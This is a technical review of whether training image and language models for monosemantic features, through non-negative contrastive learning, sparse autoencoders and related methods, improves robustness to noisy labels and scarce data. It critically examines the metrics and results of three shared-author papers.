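# Does training for monosemantic features make models more robust to noisy labels and scarce fine-tuning data?

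## The claim and the background needed to test it

An artificial neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers. This list is the network's representation of the input, and all later computation starts from it. Each position in the list is called a dimension, or a feature. In most trained networks, a single dimension takes large values for inputs with nothing obvious in common, which makes the representation hard to interpret. Interpretability research, the study of how such networks work internally, has produced several methods for making each dimension stand for one thing. Three papers from 2024 and 2025 report that, besides being easier to interpret, networks with such dimensions perform better, especially when training data are mislabelled or scarce.

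The headline figure comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after giving 90% of the training images a wrong label. A classifier using ordinary features got about 34% of the test images right, while one using features that could only be zero or positive got about 48%. Both scored 66.8% when the training labels were correct, and the gap widened steadily as the share of wrong labels rose.

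### One concept per dimension

A concept, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it, is a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts: a dog, the colour red, words of praise. It need not have a name in any human language. A monosemantic feature is a dimension that is active only for inputs sharing one concept. A polysemantic feature is a dimension that is active for several unrelated concepts. (Usage varies. Much of the literature writes "neuron" for a dimension, and Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any direction or shape in the space of activations that tracks a concept, whether or not it lines up with a single dimension.)

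Zhang and colleagues give an example of each kind. For every class in their noisy-label experiment, they found the dimension the classifier weighted most heavily, then looked at the images that activated it most strongly. These images were all boathouses for "boathouse", the class with the highest accuracy, but came from several classes for "jeans", the class with the lowest. The contrast fits their thesis, though two classes picked from the extremes can only illustrate it. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows similar mixtures in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The top images for one dimension include both deer and aeroplanes.

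The usual explanation for polysemantic features is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting concepts share dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with a very small network that had to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, the others look slightly present too. This does less harm when concepts are rare, because they seldom occur together.

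Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because other researchers have produced such neurons in networks that had enough dimensions for every concept. A training method can therefore make dimensions more monosemantic without undoing any superposition, and an argument based on the toy network may not describe what happened in a real one.

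### The training methods and the tests

Most of the image experiments start from contrastive learning (CL), which trains a network without labels. It makes two random variations of the same image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and adjusts the network so that their representations move closer together and further from those of other images. During this training, the main network, called the encoder, passes its output features to a small extra network, called the projector, which outputs a second set of features.

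Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) differs from ordinary contrastive learning only in forcing the output features to be zero or positive, usually with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that about 90% of the dimensions were then zero for any given image, while ordinary contrastive features were almost never zero. Anyone rerunning this work needs to check where the ReLU is applied. Wang and colleagues applied it to the projector output and examined interpretability there, but for their main accuracy comparison they discarded the projector, as is common, and used the encoder output. Their evidence that the features are clean therefore comes from a different set of features than their main evidence for better accuracy.

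The same technique also applies to training with labels. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. Non-negative cross-entropy (NCE) is that loss computed on features that have passed through a non-negative function such as a ReLU. Machine-learning papers also use "NCE" for "noise-contrastive estimation", a different method.

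A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that leaves the original network unchanged. It encodes the original network's features in a code with only a few non-zero entries, and learns to reconstruct them from that code. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) fixed the number of non-zero entries directly by keeping the largest few and setting the others to zero. Zhang and colleagues used this version in their image experiments.

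Researchers often measure how useful a network's features are by fitting a linear probe, which means freezing the network and training only a linear classifier on its features. Fine-tuning continues to train the network itself, usually on a smaller labelled set. Researchers can deliberately corrupt the training labels in either procedure. Symmetric label noise gives each training label a fixed probability of being replaced by a wrong class chosen uniformly at random.

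A classifier can still learn the right classes when the noise rate is 90%. With 100 classes, an image keeps its correct label with probability 0.10 and gets any particular wrong label with probability 0.90/99, or about 0.009, so the correct label is still about eleven times as likely as any other. A classifier can recover the correct class by averaging over many similar images, but it will memorise mistakes if it fits each image separately. The experiment therefore largely tests how readily a classifier overfits with each set of features.

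The image papers measure monosemanticity with semantic consistency. A dimension's semantic consistency is the share of samples in the most common class among the samples that activate it. A dimension that responded to every image in a balanced set of 100 classes would score 1%, and one that responded only to boathouses would score 100%.

Language models need different methods because they are large and their training data are not sorted into classes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a model's weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices that are added to them. Zhang and colleagues' MonoLoRA inserts ReLUs into the path through these matrices so that many of the intermediate values become zero. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024)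 extended DPO with a penalty on correlated activations and called the result DecPO.

### Why researchers expected a cost

Before these papers, the common view was that interpretable features reduce accuracy. There were decent reasons for that view, and Zhang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to it.

One reason follows from the toy network. If superposition lets two dimensions represent five concepts, then allowing only one concept per dimension discards three, and any task that depends on those three will suffer. This argument is sound when dimensions are scarce but weaker when they are plentiful, and the projector in the ImageNet-100 experiments has 2,048 output dimensions for 100 classes. A network may well encode far more concepts than there are classes, so there could still be a shortage of dimensions, but we can't tell from the toy model how large it would be.

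Sparse autoencoders provided another reason. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million code entries on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations. GPT-4's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about 10% of its pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues preferred this measure to a more forgiving one, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the more forgiving measure.

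Even so, the GPT-4 result is only indirect evidence about label noise. It measures the effect of replacing a finished model's activations with an imperfect copy. In the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a new classifier on the sparse code, so the classifier could adapt to the information the code kept. With correct labels, it scored 66.1% on ImageNet-100, against 66.8% for the classifier trained on ordinary features.

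More recent work on language models still finds a trade-off between interpretability and performance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, in the sparsest case all but about one in a thousand. The parts of a sparse model needed for a simple task were roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss, and so easier to understand. But at a fixed total size, models with more zeros predicted less well. Making the models larger improved this trade-off but did not eliminate it. Because the researchers constrained the weights and only mildly constrained the activations, this trade-off is related but not identical to the one involved in training for monosemantic features.

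Increasing monosemanticity can also make parts of a model harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, describes an activation function, the softmax linear unit, that increased the number of monosemantic neurons but made the remaining neurons harder to interpret. An average over all dimensions could hide such a change.

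None of this work tested the effect of wrong labels. Monosemantic features could slightly reduce accuracy on clean data but greatly improve it on mislabeled data, in which case both camps would be right about what they measured.

### The three papers

The claim rests mainly on the papers below. Gains are in percentage points, as the authors report them.

| Paper | Method | Model | Test | Headline gain |
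|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2024 | NCL; also NCE for training with labels | ResNet-18, a small image network | Linear probe and fine-tuning with correct labels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 | NCL over CL, on average: +0.6 (linear probe), +0.9 (fine-tuning) |
| Yan and colleagues, EMNLP 2024 | DecPO | Llama-2-7B (base and chat), Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Preference tuning on three datasets, with GPT-3.5 as the judge | +12 and +13 over DPO on the Toxicity dataset for the two Llama-2 models |
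| Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2025 | NCL, SAE, NCE and MonoLoRA | ResNet-18; Llama-2-7B-Chat | Noisy labels, noisy images, few labels, low-rank fine-tuning | NCL over CL: +13.6 with 90% wrong labels on ImageNet-100 |

ICLR is a peer-reviewed conference on machine learning, and EMNLP is one on language processing. The gains in the table are not directly comparable. For example, a 0.6-point gain in a clean linear probe measures something very different from a 13-point gain in a language model's judgments of another model's text.

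The three papers share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate laboratories would be. Yifei Wang co-wrote all three, and Qi Zhang and Yisen Wang co-wrote both image papers. Zhang and colleagues took NCL, NCE and the semantic-consistency score from the earlier paper by Wang and colleagues, so any flaw in those would affect both papers. Shared authorship is normal in a young line of research and is not evidence against the results. Opinion outside the group was not unanimous, as Yan and colleagues were replying to a proposal that training should inhibit monosemantic neurons.

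### What a judge has to settle

For images, a direct score measures whether the features became monosemantic. For language models, Zhang and colleagues substituted a count of zeros among the activations, and Yan and colleagues substituted a measure of how weakly activations correlate. A dimension that is almost always zero can still respond to two unrelated concepts when it is active.

In the 90% noise experiment, Zhang and colleagues report a spread of 0.2 points around each accuracy, so chance variation between runs does not explain the 13.6-point gain. The preference-tuning result looks less reliable because it depends on yes-or-no judgments from GPT-3.5, and on the same Toxicity dataset the gain over DPO shrinks to one point for the Llama-3 model.

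The hardest of the four questions is whether monosemanticity is the cause, because a ReLU does several things at once. It removes negative values, training with it leaves most dimensions at zero for any given image, and some dimensions can become permanently dead (86 of 512 in one case that Wang and colleagues mention). Any of these effects might make it harder for a classifier to memorise wrong labels, whether or not the remaining dimensions stand for single concepts. To show that monosemanticity is the cause, an experimenter would have to vary it while holding these other effects fixed.

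It is unclear whether the effect holds elsewhere, because the image results come from one small architecture and the language results from models of seven or eight billion parameters in a single family. The label noise is also uniform, whereas people who label photographs by hand tend to confuse classes that look alike. These errors concentrate in one or two wrong classes, so the right class loses its elevenfold advantage.

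## Making features monosemantic and measuring the result

### Non-negative contrastive learning

For NCL, Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both started from SimCLR, a widely used form of contrastive learning, and trained with a loss called InfoNCE. Write f(x) for the features of one view of an image, f(x⁺) for the features of the other view, and f(x₁⁻), f(x₂⁻) and so on for the features of views of other images. The loss for that image is

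L = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)) ) ]

The dot product, written "·", multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. SimCLR first scales each list to length 1, so the dot product runs from −1 for opposite features to 1 for identical ones. It also divides the dot products by a constant, which both papers leave out of the formula. Suppose there is only one other image. The loss is 0.31 if the two views have identical features and the other image has a dot product of 0 with them, and 0.69 if the network gives all three the same features. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the network towards the first arrangement.

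This loss depends on the features only through their dot products. Rotating all the feature vectors about the origin preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so (Rf(x))·(Rf(x′)) = f(x)·f(x′) for any rotation matrix R. Every solution therefore has infinitely many rotated versions with exactly the same loss. Wang and colleagues prove this for any contrastive loss that depends only on pairwise similarities or distances. This matters for interpretability because a network with one dimension for dogs can have the same loss as a network that spreads dogs across hundreds of dimensions.

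In the smallest example, with two images and two dimensions, a deer has the features (1, 0) and an aeroplane has (0, 1). Stacked as rows, they form the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and each dimension is active for only one image. Rotating both by 45 degrees moves the deer to (0.71, 0.71) and the aeroplane to (−0.71, 0.71). Both still have length 1 and their dot product is still 0, so the loss is the same. But the second dimension is now equally active for the deer and the aeroplane, much like the mixed dimension from CIFAR-10 in the previous section.

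Forcing the features to be zero or positive rules out this rotation, because of the −0.71, and every other rotation too. Rotating the identity matrix by an angle θ gives the rows (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ). Both sin θ and −sin θ are non-negative only if sin θ is 0, and cos θ is then non-negative only if θ is 0. The only change still allowed is swapping the two dimensions, which just relabels them.

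Real features can lie between the axes, and then the non-negativity constraint alone does not fix where they point. For example, two images whose features lie at 30 and 60 degrees from the first axis can turn together by up to 30 degrees either way and stay non-negative. Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the dimensions, if every underlying class has at least one image that belongs to that class alone. Their proof is for the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE that is easier to analyse. An image that belongs to only one class would have exactly one active dimension. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of the images had fewer than 20 active dimensions, but even the 16 sparsest images had two. No image strictly met the condition, though Wang and colleagues regard it as approximately true.

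In the ideal solution, each dimension gives the probability, up to scale, that the image belongs to one underlying class. In the theory, these classes can differ from the dataset's labels and be as narrow as a single photograph. Wang and colleagues tested the case where classes and labels coincide by treating any two CIFAR-10 images with the same label as matching views. NCL's activity then fell mostly in ten dimensions, the number of classes, while ordinary contrastive learning spread it over many. Unlike this experiment, ordinary NCL training doesn't use labels, so researchers have to measure whether its dimensions match anything a person would call a class.

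### Zeros and dead dimensions

About 90% of the feature entries become zero because non-negative numbers cannot cancel in a sum. Training pushes down the dot products between the features of unrelated images. Ordinary features can have a dot product of 0 even when every entry is nonzero, as in (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 1 − 1 = 0. With non-negative features, no term in the sum is negative, so the dot product is 0 only when the two images have no active dimension in common. Keeping thousands of unrelated images apart in this way leaves each with few active dimensions.

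The share depends on the set-up. Wang and colleagues found that 70% of the entries were zero with the spectral loss on CIFAR-10. In the same experiment, they tried the standard way to make features sparse, an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the features to the loss. The penalty lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.2%, whereas NCL reached 88.6%. They conclude that NCL beats sparsity regularisation, but the L1 penalty made only 0.03% of the entries zero, so the comparison doesn't show whether sparsity without non-negativity would have worked as well.

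A ReLU also passes back no training signal when its input is negative, so a dimension whose input is negative for every image stops learning and stays at zero permanently. This produced the 86 dead dimensions out of 512 (17%) that Wang and colleagues report. It is unclear which network this was, because the projectors they describe have 256 outputs for the CIFAR datasets and 2,048 for ImageNet-100. Dead dimensions slightly inflate the share of zeros. If 90% of all entries in such a network were zero, the share among the other dimensions would be 88%.

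Their remedy keeps the ReLU's output but borrows the gradient of GELU, a smooth curve close to ReLU that still has a slope for negative inputs. In the PyTorch programming library it is one line:

z = relu(z).detach() + gelu(z) − gelu(z).detach()

PyTorch treats a detached term as a constant when it computes gradients. The two GELU terms cancel in the output, but only one is detached, so the other supplies the gradient, and a dimension with negative inputs can recover. The trick worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but did worse than a plain ReLU on ImageNet-100, the dataset with the main result. Zhang and colleagues used the plain ReLU there, so their ImageNet-100 features may well include dead dimensions.

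Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with a batch size of 256 and a weight decay of 0.0001. For both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, they used a two-layer projector with 16,384 hidden units and 2,048 outputs. Their CIFAR-100 features have eight times as many dimensions as Wang and colleagues' features, so scores from the two papers are not interchangeable.

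### The sparse autoencoder

Given the contrastive network's features f(x), the sparse autoencoder computes

z = TopK( W_enc (f(x) − b) )

f̂(x) = W_dec z + b

and trains the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to make the squared difference between f̂(x) and f(x) small. TopK keeps only the K largest entries: with K = 2, (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3) becomes (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0). With so few entries to work with, a code reconstructs well only if each entry captures a pattern that recurs across many images, and this is why researchers hope that the entries will match concepts.

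Zhang and colleagues gave the autoencoder 2,048 inputs and 2,048 code entries, called latents, and kept 256 of them active. Researchers normally make the code much wider than the input to give each of many overlapping concepts its own dimension. A code no wider than its input adds no dimensions, so if the network holds more concepts than dimensions, some concepts must still share dimensions or be left out. The proportion of active latents, one in eight, is also high.

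Zhang and colleagues describe the autoencoder as following the "pretrained backbone", which would normally mean the encoder. But a standard ResNet-18 encoder has 512 outputs, while the projector has 2,048. If the autoencoder took the encoder's output as its input, its 2,048-dimensional code would be four times as wide as that input, and the comparison with ordinary features would involve a change in width as well as sparsity.

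### Non-negative cross-entropy

A classifier gives each class c a list of weights w_c and scores the class by the dot product f(x)·w_c. The cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is

L = −log [ exp(f(x)·w_y) / Σ_c exp(f(x)·w_c) ]

(Both papers print it without the minus sign.) It has the same form as InfoNCE, with the weights of the correct class in place of the second view. It also has the same freedom, since rotating the features and the weights together leaves it unchanged. NCE removes this freedom with a ReLU, which Wang and colleagues (2024) apply to both the features and the class weights to make them non-negative, while Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply it only to the features.

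This difference changes what the loss permits. In the earlier example, the deer has features (1, 0) and the aeroplane has (0, 1). With class weights (1, 0) for "deer" and (0, 1) for "aeroplane", each image scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. If the aeroplane's features become (1, 1) and the "deer" weights become (1, −1), the aeroplane's score for "deer" is 1 − 1 = 0. The other scores are also unchanged, so the loss is the same. All the features are still non-negative, but the first dimension is now active for both classes. The 2025 form allows this because it doesn't share the 2024 form's ban on negative weights, so any monosemanticity it produces comes from the training process and not from the loss alone.

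A second problem is that a standard ResNet-18 ends with a ReLU and an average, so its encoder output has no negative values. Applying another ReLU there would do nothing, and NCE in the 2025 form would be the same as ordinary cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues describe the classifier as following the backbone, but they report clear differences between the two losses in fine-tuning, so the ReLU presumably came after a projector or some other layer that can output negative numbers. Anyone planning a rerun can check this in their released code first.

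### Semantic consistency

Semantic consistency, the share of a dimension's active images that belong to their most common class, depends on what counts as active. Wang and colleagues computed it on test images and left out dead dimensions, and they treated values smaller than 0.00001 as zero when they counted zeros. Zhang and colleagues report these averages, in per cent:

| Setting | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
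|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, trained without labels | 1.0 (CL) | 3.1 | 8.2 (NCL) |
| ImageNet-100, trained without labels | 1.0 (CL) | 7.2 | 12.3 (NCL) |
| ImageNet-100, fine-tuned on 20% of the images | 2.1 (cross-entropy) | – | 18.4 (NCE) |
| ImageNet-100, fine-tuned with 20% wrong labels | 3.4 (cross-entropy) | – | 20.6 (NCE) |

The 1.0 in the first two rows is an artefact. NCL scores eight to twelve times as high, but its features are not necessarily that much more monosemantic. Ordinary contrastive features are almost never exactly zero, so every dimension counts as active on every image. Both datasets have 100 classes of equal size, so this gives a score of 1%. That is the lowest score possible, since the largest of 100 shares cannot be below 1%. Even a dimension with a value of 5 for boathouses and 0.01 for everything else would score 1%, though it clearly responds to boathouses.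 The baseline score therefore shows that the features are dense, but not whether they are monosemantic.

Sparse dimensions, by contrast, have an advantage because they score above 1% by luck. The ImageNet-100 validation set has 5,000 images, 50 from each of 100 classes. A dimension that is active on a random tenth of them is active on an average of five images per class, but the class with the most will have about eleven of the 500 active images, a score of about 2.2%. If the dimension is active on a random 1% of the images, the top class has about three of the 50 active images, and the score is about 6%. A dimension active on a single image scores 100%.

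Wang and colleagues note that many NCL dimensions are active for only a few images, and such dimensions raise the average whether or not they are meaningful. The autoencoder's 3.1% on CIFAR-100 looks least reliable. Shuffling the test images' class labels and recomputing the score would show how much of each figure is due to chance. This takes minutes and needs no retraining, but the published table doesn't include it.

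I would not expect luck to explain all of the 12.3%, though, and the pictures support that: the top images for NCL dimensions mostly share a class on all three datasets. (Top images are a more forgiving test, because they ignore the weaker activations that the score counts in full.)

Even so, 12.3% is far below the 100% that would mean one class per dimension. For the average NCL dimension on ImageNet-100, only about one in eight active images belongs to the most common class. Very different networks can also have the same average. A network with 11% of its dimensions perfectly pure and the rest at the 1% floor would average about 12%, as would a network in which every dimension scored 12%. The difference would be large for a classifier that can pick its dimensions.

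Zhang and colleagues give one figure that bears on this. For images that a classifier got right after training on 90% wrong labels, the most active dimension had an average consistency of 22.5% on ImageNet-100. The strongest dimensions are thus purer than the average one, but still mixed. (They describe the network only as "a frozen contrastive encoder". Ordinary contrastive features score 1.0 in their own table, so they must have used other features here or counted activity differently.)

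A low score does not prove that a dimension is polysemantic, either. If wheels appear equally often in eight of the 100 classes (cars, bicycles, prams and so on) and in no others, a dimension that is active only for wheels scores 12.5%, even though it represents exactly one concept. A dimension for the colour red would score even lower. Class purity is higher for concepts that coincide with the dataset's labels and lower for those that cut across them, so the 12.3% is compatible with anything from badly mixed dimensions to clean ones for broad concepts. In the fine-tuned rows, training has also pushed features towards the labels that the score uses, so 18.4% for NCE and 12.3% for NCL are not directly comparable.

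### Disentanglement scores

Wang and colleagues also used a measure that needs no labels. SEPIN estimates how much information about the input a dimension carries that all the other dimensions together lack. SEPIN@k is the average over the k dimensions with the highest values. On ImageNet-100, multiplied by 100, the scores were:

| | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
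| NCL | 7.43 | 5.93 | 3.87 | 0.48 |

NCL concentrates information in fewer dimensions without adding to the total. The best NCL dimensions carry far more information of their own than the best ordinary ones, but the averages over all dimensions are equal within the reported spread of 0.01. If those averages cover all 2,048 dimensions, the top 100 hold about 39% of the total for NCL and 7% for ordinary features. The remaining dimensions then average 0.31 for NCL and 0.46 for ordinary features.

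Another experiment supports the same conclusion. A linear probe was as accurate with NCL's 512 most active dimensions as with all 2,048, at 68.9%. With 512 dimensions chosen at random, accuracy fell to 64.3%, a drop of 4.6 points (the paper gives 5.6).

SEPIN measures whether information is unique to a dimension, not whether that information concerns one concept. A dimension that responded to both deer and aeroplanes would score very well if no other dimension responded to either. Wang and colleagues estimate information from the InfoNCE loss with and without the dimension. Their formula sets the information equal to the loss, although better features have a lower loss, so anyone recomputing the score should check the sign.

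They ran one test on data whose underlying properties are known: dSprites, a set of simple synthetic shapes with recorded properties such as position and size. NCL raised the mutual information gap, which measures how much more the most informative dimension reveals about each property than the second most informative one, from 0.037 to 0.065 out of a maximum of 1. NCL's dimensions were also less correlated with one another. Yan and colleagues later used low correlation between dimensions as a proxy for monosemanticity in language models.

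### Newer scores, and whether sparsity predicts them

Researchers have since proposed several other scores, but Filus and Pokuciński (2026) write in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that there is still no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity. None of the work below tested NCL or NCE, but it helps with the question of whether sparser features are more monosemantic, on which the robustness papers depend heavily.

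Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure monosemanticity without class labels, using a second, pretrained image network to compute how similar two pictures are. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) for a dimension is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the dimension. A wheel dimension could score well if the second network represents wheeled things similarly. When 71 participants judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one concept, the majority chose the set with the higher MS about 83% of the time, and always when the scores differed by more than 0.8.

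Sparse autoencoders did well on this measure even when the code was no wider than the input, with about 90% of the latents scoring higher than the original dimensions. This is somewhat reassuring about the 2,048-latent autoencoder of Zhang and colleagues, but they kept 256 latents active, while Pach and colleagues kept only about 20. Pach and colleagues also found that allowing fewer active latents raised MS but worsened the reconstruction, which accounted for 75% of the variance in the original features with 50 active latents and 31% with one.

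So within one kind of autoencoder, sparsity predicts the score, but two of their other results complicate this. The Matryoshka autoencoder, a variant that also has to reconstruct the input from nested subsets of its latents, had best scores of 0.82 to 0.86 across the layers of one model, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the plain version with the same width and the same 20 active latents. And when they widened the code while keeping the number of active latents fixed, which made the active share smaller, scores across the latents rose until the code was four times as wide as the input, then fell and ended lower than they had started.

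The comparison with the original dimensions has the same weakness as the 1.0 in the consistency table. The best original dimension had an MS of 0.01 in every layer and model tested. A dense dimension gives nearly every image a middling weight, so its MS is close to the average similarity of all pairs, regardless of what its strongest activations have in common. That average depends on the network used to measure similarity. Filus and Pokuciński found an average of 0.07 with the image network DINOv3 and 0.52 with CLIP, and the same autoencoders consistently received higher MS with CLIP.

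Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, requires no labels or judge. It takes pairs of images that activate a latent and measures how much their full sets of active latents overlap. Its correlation with MS exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders trained on DINOv3 features. But sparsity affects this score too, because it changes the minimum overlap. Two images that share only that latent overlap by 1 in 19, or 5%, if each has ten active latents, and by 1 in 127, or 0.8%, if each has 64.

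For language models, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, object to measures that record only whether a dimension is active. A dimension may be active for both sports news and business news but at clearly different levels, so its value still distinguishes them. Their score compares the full distributions of values for each concept, and runs from 0 when these coincide to 1 when they do not overlap. For four kinds of news story, the dimensions of the language model Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.37, a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents 0.65, and one with about 65,000 latents 0.71. The wider autoencoder was also slightly sparser, so the effects of width and sparsity are hard to separate. A latent that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, which again favours latents that are rarely active. Concepts still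 shared many latents in the narrower autoencoder. Among the 80 most active for each of four parts of speech, about 18% were common to all four, compared with about 38% in the model itself.

The cleanest evidence on sparsity comes from Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, who compared two autoencoders with the same sparsity. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) starts from a labelled concept, such as toxic language, and combines three quantities:

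- the accuracy a₀ with which the single best latent detects the concept;
- a local score, 2(a₀ − a₁), where a₁ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent once the first is gone;
- a global score, which is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding further latents to the best one.

FMS is a₀ multiplied by the mean of the local and global scores. It is 1 if one latent detects the concept perfectly and no other latent detects it at all. If no latent, alone or in combination, did better than guessing, FMS would be 0.25 rather than 0, because a₀ would be 0.5, the local score 0 and the global score 1.

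Härle and colleagues trained both autoencoders on the language model Llama-3-8B. Each had 24,576 latents, of which 2,048, or about 8%, were active at a time, making them sparser than the image autoencoder of Zhang and colleagues. Averaged over toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, the ordinary autoencoder had an FMS of 0.27, hardly above the score for guessing. Its best latent detected a concept with 70% accuracy, and removing that latent made almost no difference, because other latents detected the concept nearly as well. The second autoencoder had the same number of active latents but also learned from concept labels during training, and its FMS was nearly twice as high, at 0.52. It had an advantage, since FMS was measured on the same concepts it was trained on.

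This matters most for the part of the robustness claim about language models, where Zhang and colleagues relied on a count of zeros. Härle and colleagues show that a code can be more than 90% zeros and still spread each concept over dozens of latents. In their sparse code, it took an average of 41 latents to match what one latent did in the autoencoder trained with labels.

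## Training a linear classifier on noisy labels

The 13.6-point gain on ImageNet-100 comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on unlabelled images for 200 epochs, with either SimCLR or NCL, and then froze it. For a third set of features, they ran the frozen SimCLR network's output through a sparse autoencoder. They gave wrong labels to a chosen share of the training images, trained a linear classifier on each set of features for 50 epochs, and tested it on images with correct labels. Pretraining used no labels, so the wrong ones could affect only the classifier. The classifier has one weight for each pair of dimension and class, or 204,800 weights for 2,048 dimensions and 100 classes.

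### What symmetric noise leaves to learn

The right label's elevenfold lead with 100 classes and 90% noise is one case of a general formula. With K classes and symmetric noise at rate η, the right label is more common than any one wrong label by a factor of

(1 − η)(K − 1) / η

For 100 classes, this factor is 891 at 10% noise, 231 at 30%, 66 at 60% and 11 at 90%. It falls to 1 only at 99% noise.

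The same noise rate harms training far more when there are fewer classes. With ten classes and 90% noise, an image is equally likely to get any of the ten labels, so the labels contain no information about the images. With two classes, the wrong label is nine times as common as the right one, and a classifier that learned this pattern perfectly would get nearly every test image wrong.

Noise rates are also not always comparable across papers, because some papers draw the replacement label from all K classes, including the correct one. At 90% noise with 100 classes, this raises the share of correct labels from 10% to 10.9%, which hardly matters. With ten classes, it raises the share from 10% to 19%, which makes otherwise uninformative labels informative.

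CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so at 90% noise only about 50 of the images labelled "beaver" show beavers. The other 450 or so come from the remaining 99 classes, four or five from each, so beavers still outnumber each other class by about eleven to one. A classifier does well if it learns what the 50 beaver images have in common, but it has 2,048 weights for "beaver" and does badly if it uses them to fit the 450 mislabelled images individually.

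### The results

Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, with the gain over ordinary contrastive features in brackets:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | CL | Sparse autoencoder | NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0% | 66.8 ± 0.2 | 66.1 ± 0.2 (−0.7) | 66.8 ± 0.2 (+0.0) |
| | 10% | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 65.2 ± 0.2 (+1.9) | 65.5 ± 0.1 (+2.2) |
| | 30% | 60.1 ± 0.2 | 60.7 ± 0.2 (+0.6) | 63.8 ± 0.2 (+3.7) |
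| | 60% | 54.9 ± 0.4 | 58.6 ± 0.1 (+3.7) | 60.8 ± 0.2 (+5.9) |
| | 90% | 34.5 ± 0.2 | 45.7 ± 0.2 (+11.2) | 48.1 ± 0.2 (+13.6) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 54.6 ± 0.2 | 54.5 ± 0.1 (−0.1) | 52.8 ± 0.4 (−1.8) |
| | 10% | 53.2 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 0.2 (+0.7) | 54.2 ± 0.3 (+1.0) |
| | 30% | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 53.0 ± 0.3 (+0.9) | 52.7 ± 0.2 (+0.6) |
| | 60% | 49.5 ± 0.2 | 50.6 ± 0.4 (+1.1) | 51.5 ± 0.2 (+2.0) |
| | 90% | 35.4 ± 0.3 | 38.0 ± 0.1 (+2.6) | 45.0 ± 0.2 (+9.6) |

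(They also report that classifiers trained on correct labels cope better with noisy test images when they use NCL features, by about 4.5 points at the strongest Gaussian noise.)

The large gains appear only at 90% noise, which is rare in practice. At realistic noise rates, the benefit is a few points at best. *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites disagreement rates of 10–40% among specialists who label skin and tissue images, which are hard to label. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that NCL gained 2.6 points on ImageNet-100 at 20% noise and 3.6 at 40%, but only 0.7 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100.

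With 10% wrong labels on ImageNet-100, a classifier trained on ordinary features loses 3.5 points compared with training on clean labels, while one trained on NCL features loses 1.3, about 63% less. At 90% noise, the losses are 32.3 and 18.7 points, so the loss with NCL is about 42% smaller.

On CIFAR-100, NCL's accuracy oddly rose from 52.8% to 54.2% when a tenth of the labels were wrong, and in the first version it was still 53.5% when a fifth were wrong. Wrong labels add no information about the images, but they can stop a classifier from becoming overconfident. The most likely explanation is therefore that the classifier trained on correct labels had poor settings. If so, better settings might remove some or all of NCL's 1.8-point deficit on clean data.

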